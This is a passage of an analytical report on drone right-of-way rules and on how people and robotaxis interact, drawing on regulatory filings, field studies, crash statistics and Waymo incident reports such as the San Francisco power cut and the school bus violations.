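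A small drone that meets ASTM's standard would avoid 70% of near collisions with non-cooperative aircraft (a ratio of 0.3), even if the other pilot never saw it. ASSURE concludes that this roughly matches human performance, but it matches only pilots who react quickly and turn hard. In ASSURE's standard case, with a 12-second delay and a standard turn, two pilots avoid 42% of near collisions.

The simulation results are also less precise than they appear, because they probably come from a set of 100 encounters, not the 10,000 to which ASSURE attributes them. Every near-collision ratio is a multiple of 1/320, as would result from simulating 32 near collisions ten times each. The smaller set, which ASSURE also used, contained exactly 32 near collisions.

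The results change when the other aircraft is a drone. A pilot looking out alone for the drone, a 60% scale Piper Cub, avoided 7% to 24% of near collisions, depending on how quickly they reacted and how hard they turned. The drone therefore has to do most of the avoiding.

### Waivers that rely on broadcasts

US drone operators need a waiver or exemption from the FAA to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight, meaning farther away than they can see it, and must explain how it will detect and avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers, and GAO found that most relied on ADS-B In, a receiver that picks up other aircraft's broadcasts.

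Drone operators like ADS-B In because it works from several miles away and gives an aircraft's speed as well as its position. But it cannot detect an aircraft that has no transmitter. Hills can also block the signal at low altitude, and jamming or false GPS signals can affect many aircraft at once. Pilots' groups therefore want drones to carry a second kind of sensor, an approach GAO's report calls ADS-B "Plus". The FAA has approved some operators who combine ADS-B with radar or microphones.

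The large number of waivers does not show that receivers alone are safe. Silent aircraft may be rare where these drones fly, and a close pass that neither side detects leaves no record.

The FAA's long-term plan is for all aircraft to share their positions electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035. GAO found that the agency had not specified who would do what, or by when, to let drones and other aircraft exchange information. It recommended that the FAA do so, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

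### The proposed right-of-way rule

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a set of rules called Part 108, which would let approved operators fly drones beyond visual line of sight without a separate waiver. Under current rules for small drones, the drone always gives way. Under Part 108, it would still give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B Out or another approved device, but it would have presumptive right of way over those that do not. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists four exceptions, in which the drone must yield:

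- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting.
- The encounter takes place in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The drone is over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

The proposal would also require drones to be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast, but only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Aircraft in Class B and C airspace generally have to broadcast already, so part of this requirement applies where non-broadcasting aircraft are rarest.

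Over farmland, a crop duster without a transmitter could meet a drone that has only an ADS-B receiver and so cannot detect it. The crop duster's pilot, not the drone, would have to give way, but the pilot is unlikely to see a small drone in time. The right-of-way rule would settle who was at fault, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for cars, but it would do little to prevent the collision.

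The FAA knew about part of this problem. In 2022 an advisory committee, whose members included Amazon Prime Air and the drone delivery company Wing, recommended that unequipped crewed aircraft yield to drones. According to GAO, the FAA responded that the recommendation did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military flights that may switch it off, and that giving way would be a challenge for these aircraft. The 2025 proposal kept the basic idea and added exceptions.

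CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 analysis from a Washington research institute, criticises the use of population density to decide where a drone must detect silent aircraft. Density matters for what happens when a drone falls to the ground, but it is a poor measure of how likely the drone is to meet a low-flying aircraft, because some sparsely populated areas have a lot of low-flying traffic. CSIS recommends requiring independent detection wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting a silent aircraft.

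### Who should pay to be visible

The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed right of way. Drone operators want a rule that lets them expand. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, argues that the patchwork of waivers has kept operations small. According to CSIS, some manufacturers consider even the limited requirement to detect silent aircraft unrealistic and want more crewed aircraft to broadcast. A transmitter on one glider makes it visible to every drone with a receiver. Without that signal, each drone needs its own sensor or ground radar coverage. There are also far more drones than crewed aircraft, so equipping the crewed aircraft may well be cheaper overall.

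Pilots' associations reply that drone operators, as the newcomers, should bear the burden. They argue that glider and crop-duster pilots were there first and gain little from parcel deliveries, and that many old aircraft cannot reasonably be fitted with the equipment. Some pilots also object to being tracked. One group told GAO that its members feared the authorities would use ADS-B to enforce noise rules. Such objections are another reason why making right of way depend on broadcasting might not persuade every pilot to broadcast.

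The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost, according to *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, an article by AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners. As a compromise, the FAA proposed a cheap portable device for pilots who want to keep their right of way. The device would also work in a glider or balloon with no electrical system.

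But such a device may not be available. The FAA has written a standard for a simple beacon, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, but no manufacturer had built one when GAO investigated, partly because of the cost of development. In 2024 the FAA and industry tested prototypes of portable ADS-B devices. The signal weakened depending on where in the cockpit the device was mounted, which way it faced and how the aircraft was built, and these losses multiplied. If each one halved the signal's power, an eighth would remain, and the range would fall to about a third. The pilot would expect drones to yield, but a drone beyond that range would not detect the aircraft.

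In January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation for 14 days on these matters alone. It asked which devices already exist, how quickly others could reach the market, whether they could protect a pilot's anonymity, and whether they should warn the pilot when they stop working. The FAA reported wide support for broader use of broadcasting, especially with cheap portable devices, and a smaller group that opposed new equipment for crewed aircraft. It said this group preferred to put the duty on drones but offered no solution to the practical problems other commenters had raised. That criticism is fair when applied to demands for sensors that small drones can't yet carry, but it doesn't answer the objection that pilots can't yield to drones they can't see.

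The White House's regulatory review office received the final rule on 10 July 2026. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), it was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress.

### Beacons for cars, cyclists and pedestrians

The US road-safety regulator considered a similar idea in 2017, when it proposed requiring new cars to broadcast their position and speed to each other, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Companies have demonstrated bicycle transmitters and phone apps that make pedestrians detectable. Cyclists have objected, as glider pilots have, that the people most at risk would have to pay for protection from someone else's machine.

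Automated cars depend less on such devices than drones do. A car at 15 m/s can stop in about 22 m, and its sensors can usually detect a pedestrian at that distance. A drone may need to detect a light aircraft more than a kilometre away. Beacons would help a car mainly with people hidden from its sensors, such as a child about to step out from behind a parked van. The 2017 proposal also would not have changed right of way, so a driver without a transmitter would have kept the same priority as everyone else.

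## Measurements and surveys from public roads

On public roads, researchers can record how people respond to automated cars without staging the encounters, but they cannot control which people they observe. For example, a driver behind a driverless taxi in central Phoenix differs from a driver behind a van on a motorway in much more than the vehicle ahead.

### Drivers who can tell that the car is automated

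In the cleanest comparison, *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same 10 drivers followed both an automated and a human-driven car. Each driver made 14 runs, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. When the two cars looked alike, the drivers followed them in much the same way. When they could see which one was automated, some trusted it, some distrusted it and others took no notice. The researchers concluded that the drivers were responding to their trust in the technology, not to how the car drove.

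Opposite reactions like these can cancel out in an average. If three drivers in ten followed an automated car 0.3 seconds more closely, three followed 0.3 seconds less closely and four did not react, the average gap would stay the same even though six drivers had adapted. Ten drivers are also too few to reveal a small difference in how people follow cars that look alike.

### Lane changes around Waymo's cars

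Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, looked for differences on public roads. They extracted 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 20-second clips from the sensors of Waymo's cars in several American cities. Waymo is a driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. For each lane change, they studied the vehicle that changed lanes and the vehicle behind it in the new lane.

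Chung and colleagues used a clustering program to sort lane-changers into two groups based on ten measurements, such as how long the lane change took. The program also sorted the vehicles behind them into two groups, based on four measurements. They called the groups "cooperative" and "defective". Cooperative lane-changers took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 for the defective group, and crossed the line at a shallower angle. Cooperative vehicles behind braked harder and lost speed.

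| Lane-changer | Vehicle behind | Lane changes | Lane-changer cooperative | Vehicle behind cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 5,397 | 57% | 25% |
| Human | Waymo | 1,706 | 61% | 33% |
| Waymo | Human | 533 | 69% | 32% |

Human drivers moved over a little more gently in front of a Waymo car than in front of another human, and they slowed more often for a Waymo car that was moving over. This is at most weak evidence against exploitation, because none of the ten measurements behind the labels is the distance to the following vehicle, which exploitation would change. The researchers used that distance only to predict the behaviour. A driver who expects a Waymo car to brake can therefore move slowly into a short gap and still count as cooperative. A following vehicle that brakes also counts as cooperative, whether its driver was being courteous or reacting to someone cutting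 in.

Chung and colleagues then estimated the game that drivers seemed to be playing. In their model, the probability that a driver cooperates is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\,(U_C - U_D)}}$$

- $U_C$ and $U_D$ are the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting.
- $\lambda$ measures how consistently the driver chooses the better option, much like $\beta$ in Tian and colleagues' safety controller.

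Human lane-changers had a $\lambda$ of 1.5 when a Waymo car was behind them and 1.2 when a human driver was. This is weak evidence that drivers act more consistently around automated cars, perhaps because they find these cars easier to predict. The model also estimates the payoffs separately for each pairing, and doubling $\lambda$ while halving the payoffs gives exactly the same probabilities. Only a penalty on large coefficients distinguishes a higher $\lambda$ from larger payoffs.

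The payoffs matched the game of chicken for only 4 lane-changers and 54 vehicles behind. Both vehicles "defected" in 2,476 lane changes, nearly a third of the total, so mutual defection here means a brisk lane change in front of a car that doesn't slow down, whereas in the crosswalk game it means a collision. The mismatch therefore does not undermine the models of pedestrians and cars.

In a field test with 18 participants, cited by Chung and colleagues, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) found that drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an approaching automated car than in front of a human-driven one, and left less room after overtaking it. Liu's *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (2022) notes that a person was secretly controlling the automated car. The result is consistent with the assumption in Song's cut-in model that drivers need less room in front of a machine,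 but the sample is very small.

### What the Waymo clips leave out

Chung and colleagues present their study as a demonstration of a method because the Waymo dataset has known inaccuracies. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) checked the dataset against independent video. In January 2023 a helicopter filmed driverless taxis from 500 feet as they drove through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler. The team converted the video into vehicle paths and compared 60 of the distances with measurements made by hand. The distances from the video were typically off by about a metre.

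The behaviour in the video at traffic lights, in car-following and in lane changes fell outside the range in the Waymo clips. The clips contained too few short following gaps and too little abrupt braking. One possible cause is that Waymo's software estimates each vehicle's position using earlier and later frames, which smooths the path. Half a second of braking at 6 m/s², averaged over a second and a half, looks like gentle braking at 2 m/s². When an automated car handles a cut-in successfully, the only trace may be brief braking of this kind, which smoothing can remove.

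Zhang and colleagues also stress that the video was recorded in Phoenix in 2023, while the clips come from several cities before 2021. Waymo has not added new driving to the dataset since its first release, so studies that use it describe how automated cars drove and how people responded more than five years ago. The clips are also too short to show whether a driver stuck behind an automated car for several minutes loses patience.

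### How speed and place distort the comparison

Combining recordings from several sources gives researchers more data but makes like-for-like comparisons harder. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, assembled more than 10 million four-second segments in which one vehicle follows another. The sources include Waymo, Lyft's automated cars and a recording of motorway traffic. The researchers fitted each segment with the Intelligent Driver Model, in which a driver who follows at a steady speed $v$ keeps a gap of

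$$s = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta}}}$$

- $s_0$ is the gap the driver leaves when stationary.
- $T$ is the time gap the driver prefers.
- $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
- $\delta$ controls how the driver eases off when approaching that speed.

With $s_0$ = 2 m, $T$ = 1.5 s, $v_0$ = 30 m/s and $\delta$ = 4, a driver at 10 m/s keeps a gap of about 17 m.

Automated cars kept longer time gaps than human drivers at 10 m/s but shorter ones at 20 and 30 m/s, so by this measure they were conservative at city speeds but not at motorway speeds. Most of the differences depended more on whether the following vehicle was automated than on whether the leading one was. An exception was $s_0$, which tended to be small when people followed automated cars. Lyu and colleagues think this partly reflects how close together the vehicles happened to be in the recordings,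 though it might also be a sign of trust.

The average gap people leave behind automated cars can differ from the gap they leave behind human drivers just because the recordings come from different roads. If people keep a 2.0-second gap on city streets and a 1.2-second gap on motorways, whatever they are following, and 80% of the recordings behind automated cars come from cities, the average gap behind automated cars is 1.84 seconds. If only 30% of the recordings behind human drivers come from cities, the average gap behind human drivers is 1.44 seconds. People would then seem to leave 0.4 seconds more behind automated cars. Lyu and colleagues warn that their own results have this problem. The short gaps of automated cars at high speed may arise partly because the high-speed recordings come from motorways.

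A simulator study avoids the problem by testing each driver under several conditions. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) used this design with automated trucks to separate drivers who change how they follow from drivers who follow as before but end up behind different vehicles.

Lyu and colleagues also used the fitted behaviour to simulate a line of 100 vehicles. In the least stable mixtures, with many automated cars in a row at 10 m/s, a slow change of speed at the front could be about 3.5 times as large at the back. Each of the 99 followers would need to enlarge the change by only about 1.3% to produce this. The researchers see more to gain from a smoother response to the car in front than from longer gaps, which would reduce the road's capacity.

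### Waymo's crash record

The trajectory studies cover encounters that nearly always end without contact. Crashes are rare, but Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without a human driver for crash rates to be informative. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that over 271 million miles they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the same result as a percentage. Together the figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

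The counts are much smaller for crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo reported a 94% reduction up to March 2026, or 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. Chance could easily have changed that count by one or two. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's own count, the true reduction could be between about 82% and 99%. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a similar figure from the September update.

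The human benchmark is the average crash rate on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates. Quartz (2026) describes it as the record of human drivers on identical routes, which overstates how closely the two match. Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault, and takes the data on its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It publishes the crash identifiers, the miles driven in each location and the benchmark figures, so others can repeat the calculation.

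The human benchmark has to match where the automated cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, so their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 5.2. If the fleet had 2.8 crashes per million miles, its crash rate would equal the human average but be 46% below the matched rate. Waymo's "dynamic benchmark" adjusts for this difference in location.

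The human benchmark also has to include the same kinds of crashes as Waymo's count. Drivers often settle minor collisions without reporting them, while Waymo has to report its own. Injuries and airbag deployments are less likely to be missing from either count, and Waymo (2025) changed its public figures to focus on the most severe outcomes. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives better than a competent human, which is the standard used to define conservatism.

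The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found in its own comparison 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

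Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. The city accounted for only about 7% of Waymo's miles up to March 2026, so a good overall figure can hide a poor result there. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers in Austin and 82% less often elsewhere, the combined reduction would still be 76%. Analysts quoted by Quartz also say that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

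### Being struck from behind

If a cautious car brakes unexpectedly, the driver behind may run into it. Liu cites a finding that more than 60% of automated cars' crashes were rear-end collisions, while 14% of conventional cars' crashes involved being struck from behind. Liu infers that automated cars probably behaved in ways other drivers did not expect.

If automated cars are struck from behind in a larger share of their crashes, that doesn't by itself show that drivers run into them more often. Suppose that, over some distance, human-driven cars have 100 crashes and are struck from behind in 14 of them. An automated car that avoids most other crashes might have 20 over the same distance and be struck from behind in 12. Its share would be 60% rather than 14%, although drivers ran into it slightly less often.

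The rate at which other vehicles run into an automated car is its overall crash rate multiplied by the share of its crashes that are of this kind. If it has 68% fewer crashes than a human driver, others run into it less often than they run into a human-driven car only if such crashes make up less than 44% of its total. If it has 82% fewer, the threshold is 78%. The 60% share lies between these thresholds, so the conclusion depends on which overall figure is right. The 60% also comes from older test fleets and may include cases in which the automated car hit the vehicle in front.

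Even a correct rate would not show why the car had braked. The car might have been too cautious, another driver might have cut in, or the driver behind might have been following too closely. Waymo's totals do limit how much harm caution can have done. They include crashes caused by other drivers, so any extra rear-end crashes with injuries were fewer than the injury crashes its cars avoided. But the totals are almost no help in measuring exploitation, because a driver who pushes in causes no crash if the automated car brakes in time.

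### Interviews with people who live among driverless cars

Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It’s just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operate. The researchers turned away anyone who never met the cars as a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or driver. These were the main responses people described:

| Response to the automated car | People who mentioned it |
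|---|---|
| Being more cautious | 19 |
| Letting it pass first | 17 |
| Keeping a greater distance | 15 |
| Resisting it | 14 |
| Speeding up to overtake it | 10 |
| Taking advantage of it | 10 |

Caution was more common than taking advantage, but the figures do not show how common either is in the population. Of the participants who gave their education, 82% had a university degree. The interviews were also open-ended, so the last row leaves out anyone who had cut off an automated car but did not mention it.

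People who distrusted the cars were more likely to wait or keep their distance, and people who trusted the cars were more likely to take advantage of them. One participant, who also rode in the cars often, said "I can definitely merge in front of that robot car". Millard-Ball's argument predicts this link, but the correlations are weak evidence by themselves because the researchers compared about 80 themes with each other. That makes more than 3,000 pairs, and about 150 of them would pass the usual significance test by chance.

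Eighteen participants called the cars unpredictable, and ten called them predictable. Seven described a car that stopped abruptly and soon moved off again, and 27 had seen cars get stuck. Seventeen reported more frustration or anger, for example when a car hesitated at a junction. People nearby may take such a hesitation as an offer to go first, as drivers did in Zgonnikov and colleagues' simulator study. On a real street, the car may then move off just as the other person does.

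Some of the complaints were about a different technology, Teslas with partial automation, which need an attentive driver. One participant had been hit on a motorway by a Tesla whose driver was asleep.

### Readiness to "bully"

Liu describes *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, a 2020 survey by Liu, Du and colleagues of 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea. Participants read about 11 situations, involving either only automated cars or only human drivers, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to behave aggressively. Those who read about automated cars reported a greater intention to bully them than the others did to bully human drivers.

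Across both countries, people's attitude to automated cars explained less than 1% of the variation in their intention to bully them (correlation −0.087). A later survey from the same group asked about courtesy and patience instead, and found similar intentions towards the two kinds of car. Liu suggests that people may treat the two differently only when the car or the driver behaves badly.

The respondents in China and South Korea imagined encounters, in which aggression carries no risk, while the American interviewees described real ones. The 2020 survey can show a difference in attitude toward automated cars and human drivers because it compared the two, which the interviews did not do systematically. The interviews show that some people do cut in front of automated cars.

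### Exploitation, harassment and vandalism

Both studies use categories broader than exploitation. The 2020 survey defined bullying as improper or violent behaviour intended to damage or impede another vehicle, but one of its situations was overtaking a slow car on the right. A driver might do this to any slow car, and it does not depend on the other car giving way.

The interview category "taking advantage" also combines different behaviours. The participant who merged in front of robot cars wanted the space and expected them to yield, which is exploitation. Another stepped off the kerb at the last moment to make cars stop, because it was fun. A third cycled more and more slowly to see whether the car behind would stop as well. These last two gained no priority they needed, so harassment is a better word for what they did. "Resisting" covers criticism on social media, avoiding the cars,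 protests and physical attacks, so the 14 people in that row were not all attackers.

Liu, Zhai and Li also studied harassment, showing 956 people a video of a car that braked hard in front of another for no reason. Some participants believed that the car behind was automated, and others that a human was driving it. When the questions reminded participants whether the victim was automated or human, those who believed it was automated judged the braking less harshly.

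The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A car that gives way less often might discourage drivers who push in to save time. It might also discourage people who enjoy making it stop, but at greater risk to them. It would not stop someone from slashing its tyres, and might make that person angrier.

### How far the field matches the laboratory

Field and laboratory studies both suggest that people's expectations affect how they behave around automated cars. In virtual reality, pedestrians mostly took more risks with automated cars only when researchers had promised them that the cars would stop. The residents whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed fit this pattern, since many remained wary and some of those who trusted the cars cut in front of them.

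We cannot yet compare how often people take advantage of automated cars with how often they take advantage of human drivers. Ten of the 52 people interviewed mentioned taking advantage of the cars, but nobody counted how often they did so or how often they cut off human drivers. The interviews also took place before late April 2024, when Waymo had driven only a small part of its 271 million miles, and people have since had much more time to learn that the cars stop.

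None of these studies compares the gaps that drivers accept in front of a real robotaxi with those they accept in front of human drivers at the same junction and hour. Roadside observation at a busy junction in Phoenix or San Francisco, like that of De Ceunynck and colleagues in Belgium, would remove most of the differences in place and speed. It would not show whether a driver who pushed in had noticed that the other car was automated.

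## Incident reports and changes made by operators

Traffic recordings show what an automated car did, but seldom what its software predicted other people would do. Reports on single incidents often include those predictions, because operators keep detailed logs and regulators can demand an explanation. The reports also describe what the operator changed afterwards.

### Three early cases

In 2015 the New York Times described a Google test car that had failed to get through a four-way stop in 2009. Its software waited for the other cars to stop completely, but their drivers kept creeping forward to gain an advantage. By 2011 Google's engineers had programmed the cars to edge forward when their turn came, to show other drivers they meant to go. This less cautious behavior solved the problem only because the engineers had understood how drivers claim a turn.

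In February 2016, a self-driving Google car in Mountain View, California, had moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane when sandbags blocked its way. It pulled back towards the middle at about 2 mph, in front of a city bus coming up from behind. The software predicted that the bus would slow down, and the test driver thought so too, but it didn't, and the car hit its side. Google accepted some of the responsibility and changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles will yield less often than cars. Either more caution or a better prediction of how bus drivers behave would have prevented the crash.

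Tesla deliberately programmed its Full Self-Driving beta, which a human driver had to supervise, to copy an informal norm. The software could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected nobody moving nearby and the speed limits were low. Many people do the same, including the drivers in Georgia who turned right without stopping when nobody else was there. But rolling stops are illegal, and after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and switched the feature off. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature. The regulator would not let a manufacturer program this offence, even though police often overlook it in human drivers.

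### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

Waymo, which began as Google's car project, was known for years for cars that gave way. In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that when a Waymo car and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the human go first. Bindley says that between human drivers, the more assertive one usually goes first, regardless of which car is on the right. A car that waits for the other driver to offer it the first turn will go second in nearly all of these ties.

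Waymo changed this during 2025. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that Waymo's engineers had been testing more humanlike driving habits to get passengers to their destinations sooner. David Margines, a director of product management, argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what other drivers expect. In December, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, describing the aim as "confidently assertive" driving. Ludwick said that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

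Ludwick also pointed out that road rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line and should not obstruct traffic, so a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck has to break one of these rules. Waymo's cars now go around the truck, as most people would.

Neither manager gave people exploiting the cars as a reason. The comparison of the older cars to a nice guy "tired of being taken advantage of" is the reporter Bindley's own, and the article has no figures on how often people took advantage of them.

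Residents disagreed about the results. One regular passenger, who had sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, now found the cars good enough for trips downtown, although they sometimes passed other vehicles uncomfortably closely. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, was surprised when a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as Schreiber had walked past its front. Another resident followed two Waymo cars that changed lanes at the same moment in a tunnel. Bindley watched one leave a four-way stop alongside the car in the next lane, without waiting its turn, and then change lanes without signalling. In San Bruno, south of the city, police stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not fine it because it had no driver. California was due to make operators liable for such offences from July 2026, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro*.

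Only some of these changes make the cars behave more as other drivers expect. Drivers expect a car to go around a delivery truck or take its turn in a tie. Unsignalled lane changes are also common, but they make a car harder to predict, which weakens Margines's argument. Schreiber was surprised for a different reason. Many human drivers pull away once a pedestrian is clear of the bumper, but people in San Francisco had spent years learning that Waymo's cars would wait. A software update can change a whole fleet within days, and the people around the cars need longer to adjust.

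Nobody has published a measurement of the change's effect. Margines said that the more human habits had made the cars safer, but SFist reported the claim without seeing Waymo's data. Waymo's overall crash figures combine miles from before and after the change, so they cannot isolate its effect. There is also no count of how often people pushed in front of the cars before or after the change. Some hesitation remained, since one reader told Axios in May 2026 about cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles (*What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo*, 2026).

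### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the software also sends a request to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from an office, and the car waits for confirmation that it may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks in its early days as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

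This time the assistants could not keep up. Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They crossed dark junctions without much trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops happened because the cars were in the same traffic jams as other vehicles, not because of dark signals.

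A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose 10 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are standing at junctions, and the last of them waits five minutes. More cars in the same jam will then reach more dark signals.

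SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarises a hearing that city politicians held in March 2026. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled cars is nearly twice the number Waymo had in the area, and probably counts stops rather than cars. Waymo apologised at the hearing but would not disclose how many cars each remote assistant looks after.

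Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggests that freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent. Waiting was a sensible precaution for each car, but hundreds of cars waited in the same place within an hour or so.

Waymo's remedy was to make its cars less cautious, which would have helped here. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests, and an alert warns staff when requests suddenly increase. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, proposed a different remedy in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), calling on the federal government to require backup remote operations for such failures.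 Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rule-making needed to address.

The problem came back with other causes. After stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November the company paused its service in the city when several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026), which marking regions without electricity does not prevent.

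Bolder driving can also be a mistake at a dark junction. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of these junctions, and an officer's signals override both traffic lights and the four-way-stop rule. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026 because they had driven into closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Nothing published links these faults to the changes made after the power cut. In the same month, California ordered the company off its freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", after what Waymo described as encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). These cases support more caution, or at least better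 recognition of temporary instructions.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped until it stops signaling. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this.

NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a news report about one of them. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

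Waymo explained a more general fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software includes features that keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was delaying the bus, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

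A school bus stays where it is while its stop arm is out, so the car had no need to move out of its way, and a fixed rule works better here than a prediction. The remedy amounts to such a rule, since the software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall report attributes the problem to the change in prediction and does not mention the more assertive driving style, which became a public topic at about the same time.

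The violations continued. The Austin school district had documented 23 of them by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026), and districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

One later incident had a quite different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, reconstructs it from video. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. Three cars then overtook the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the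 bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were therefore not Waymo's and probably had human drivers. Software trained to imitate the traffic around it that morning would have learned to drive past children boarding a bus. The car was cautious enough to stop and ask the assistant, but the answer was wrong. More caution would have helped, such as a rule that the car stays stopped while its own cameras show the stop arm, whatever the assistant replies. Asking people can be slow, as it was during San Francisco's power cut, and their answers can also be wrong, as in this case.

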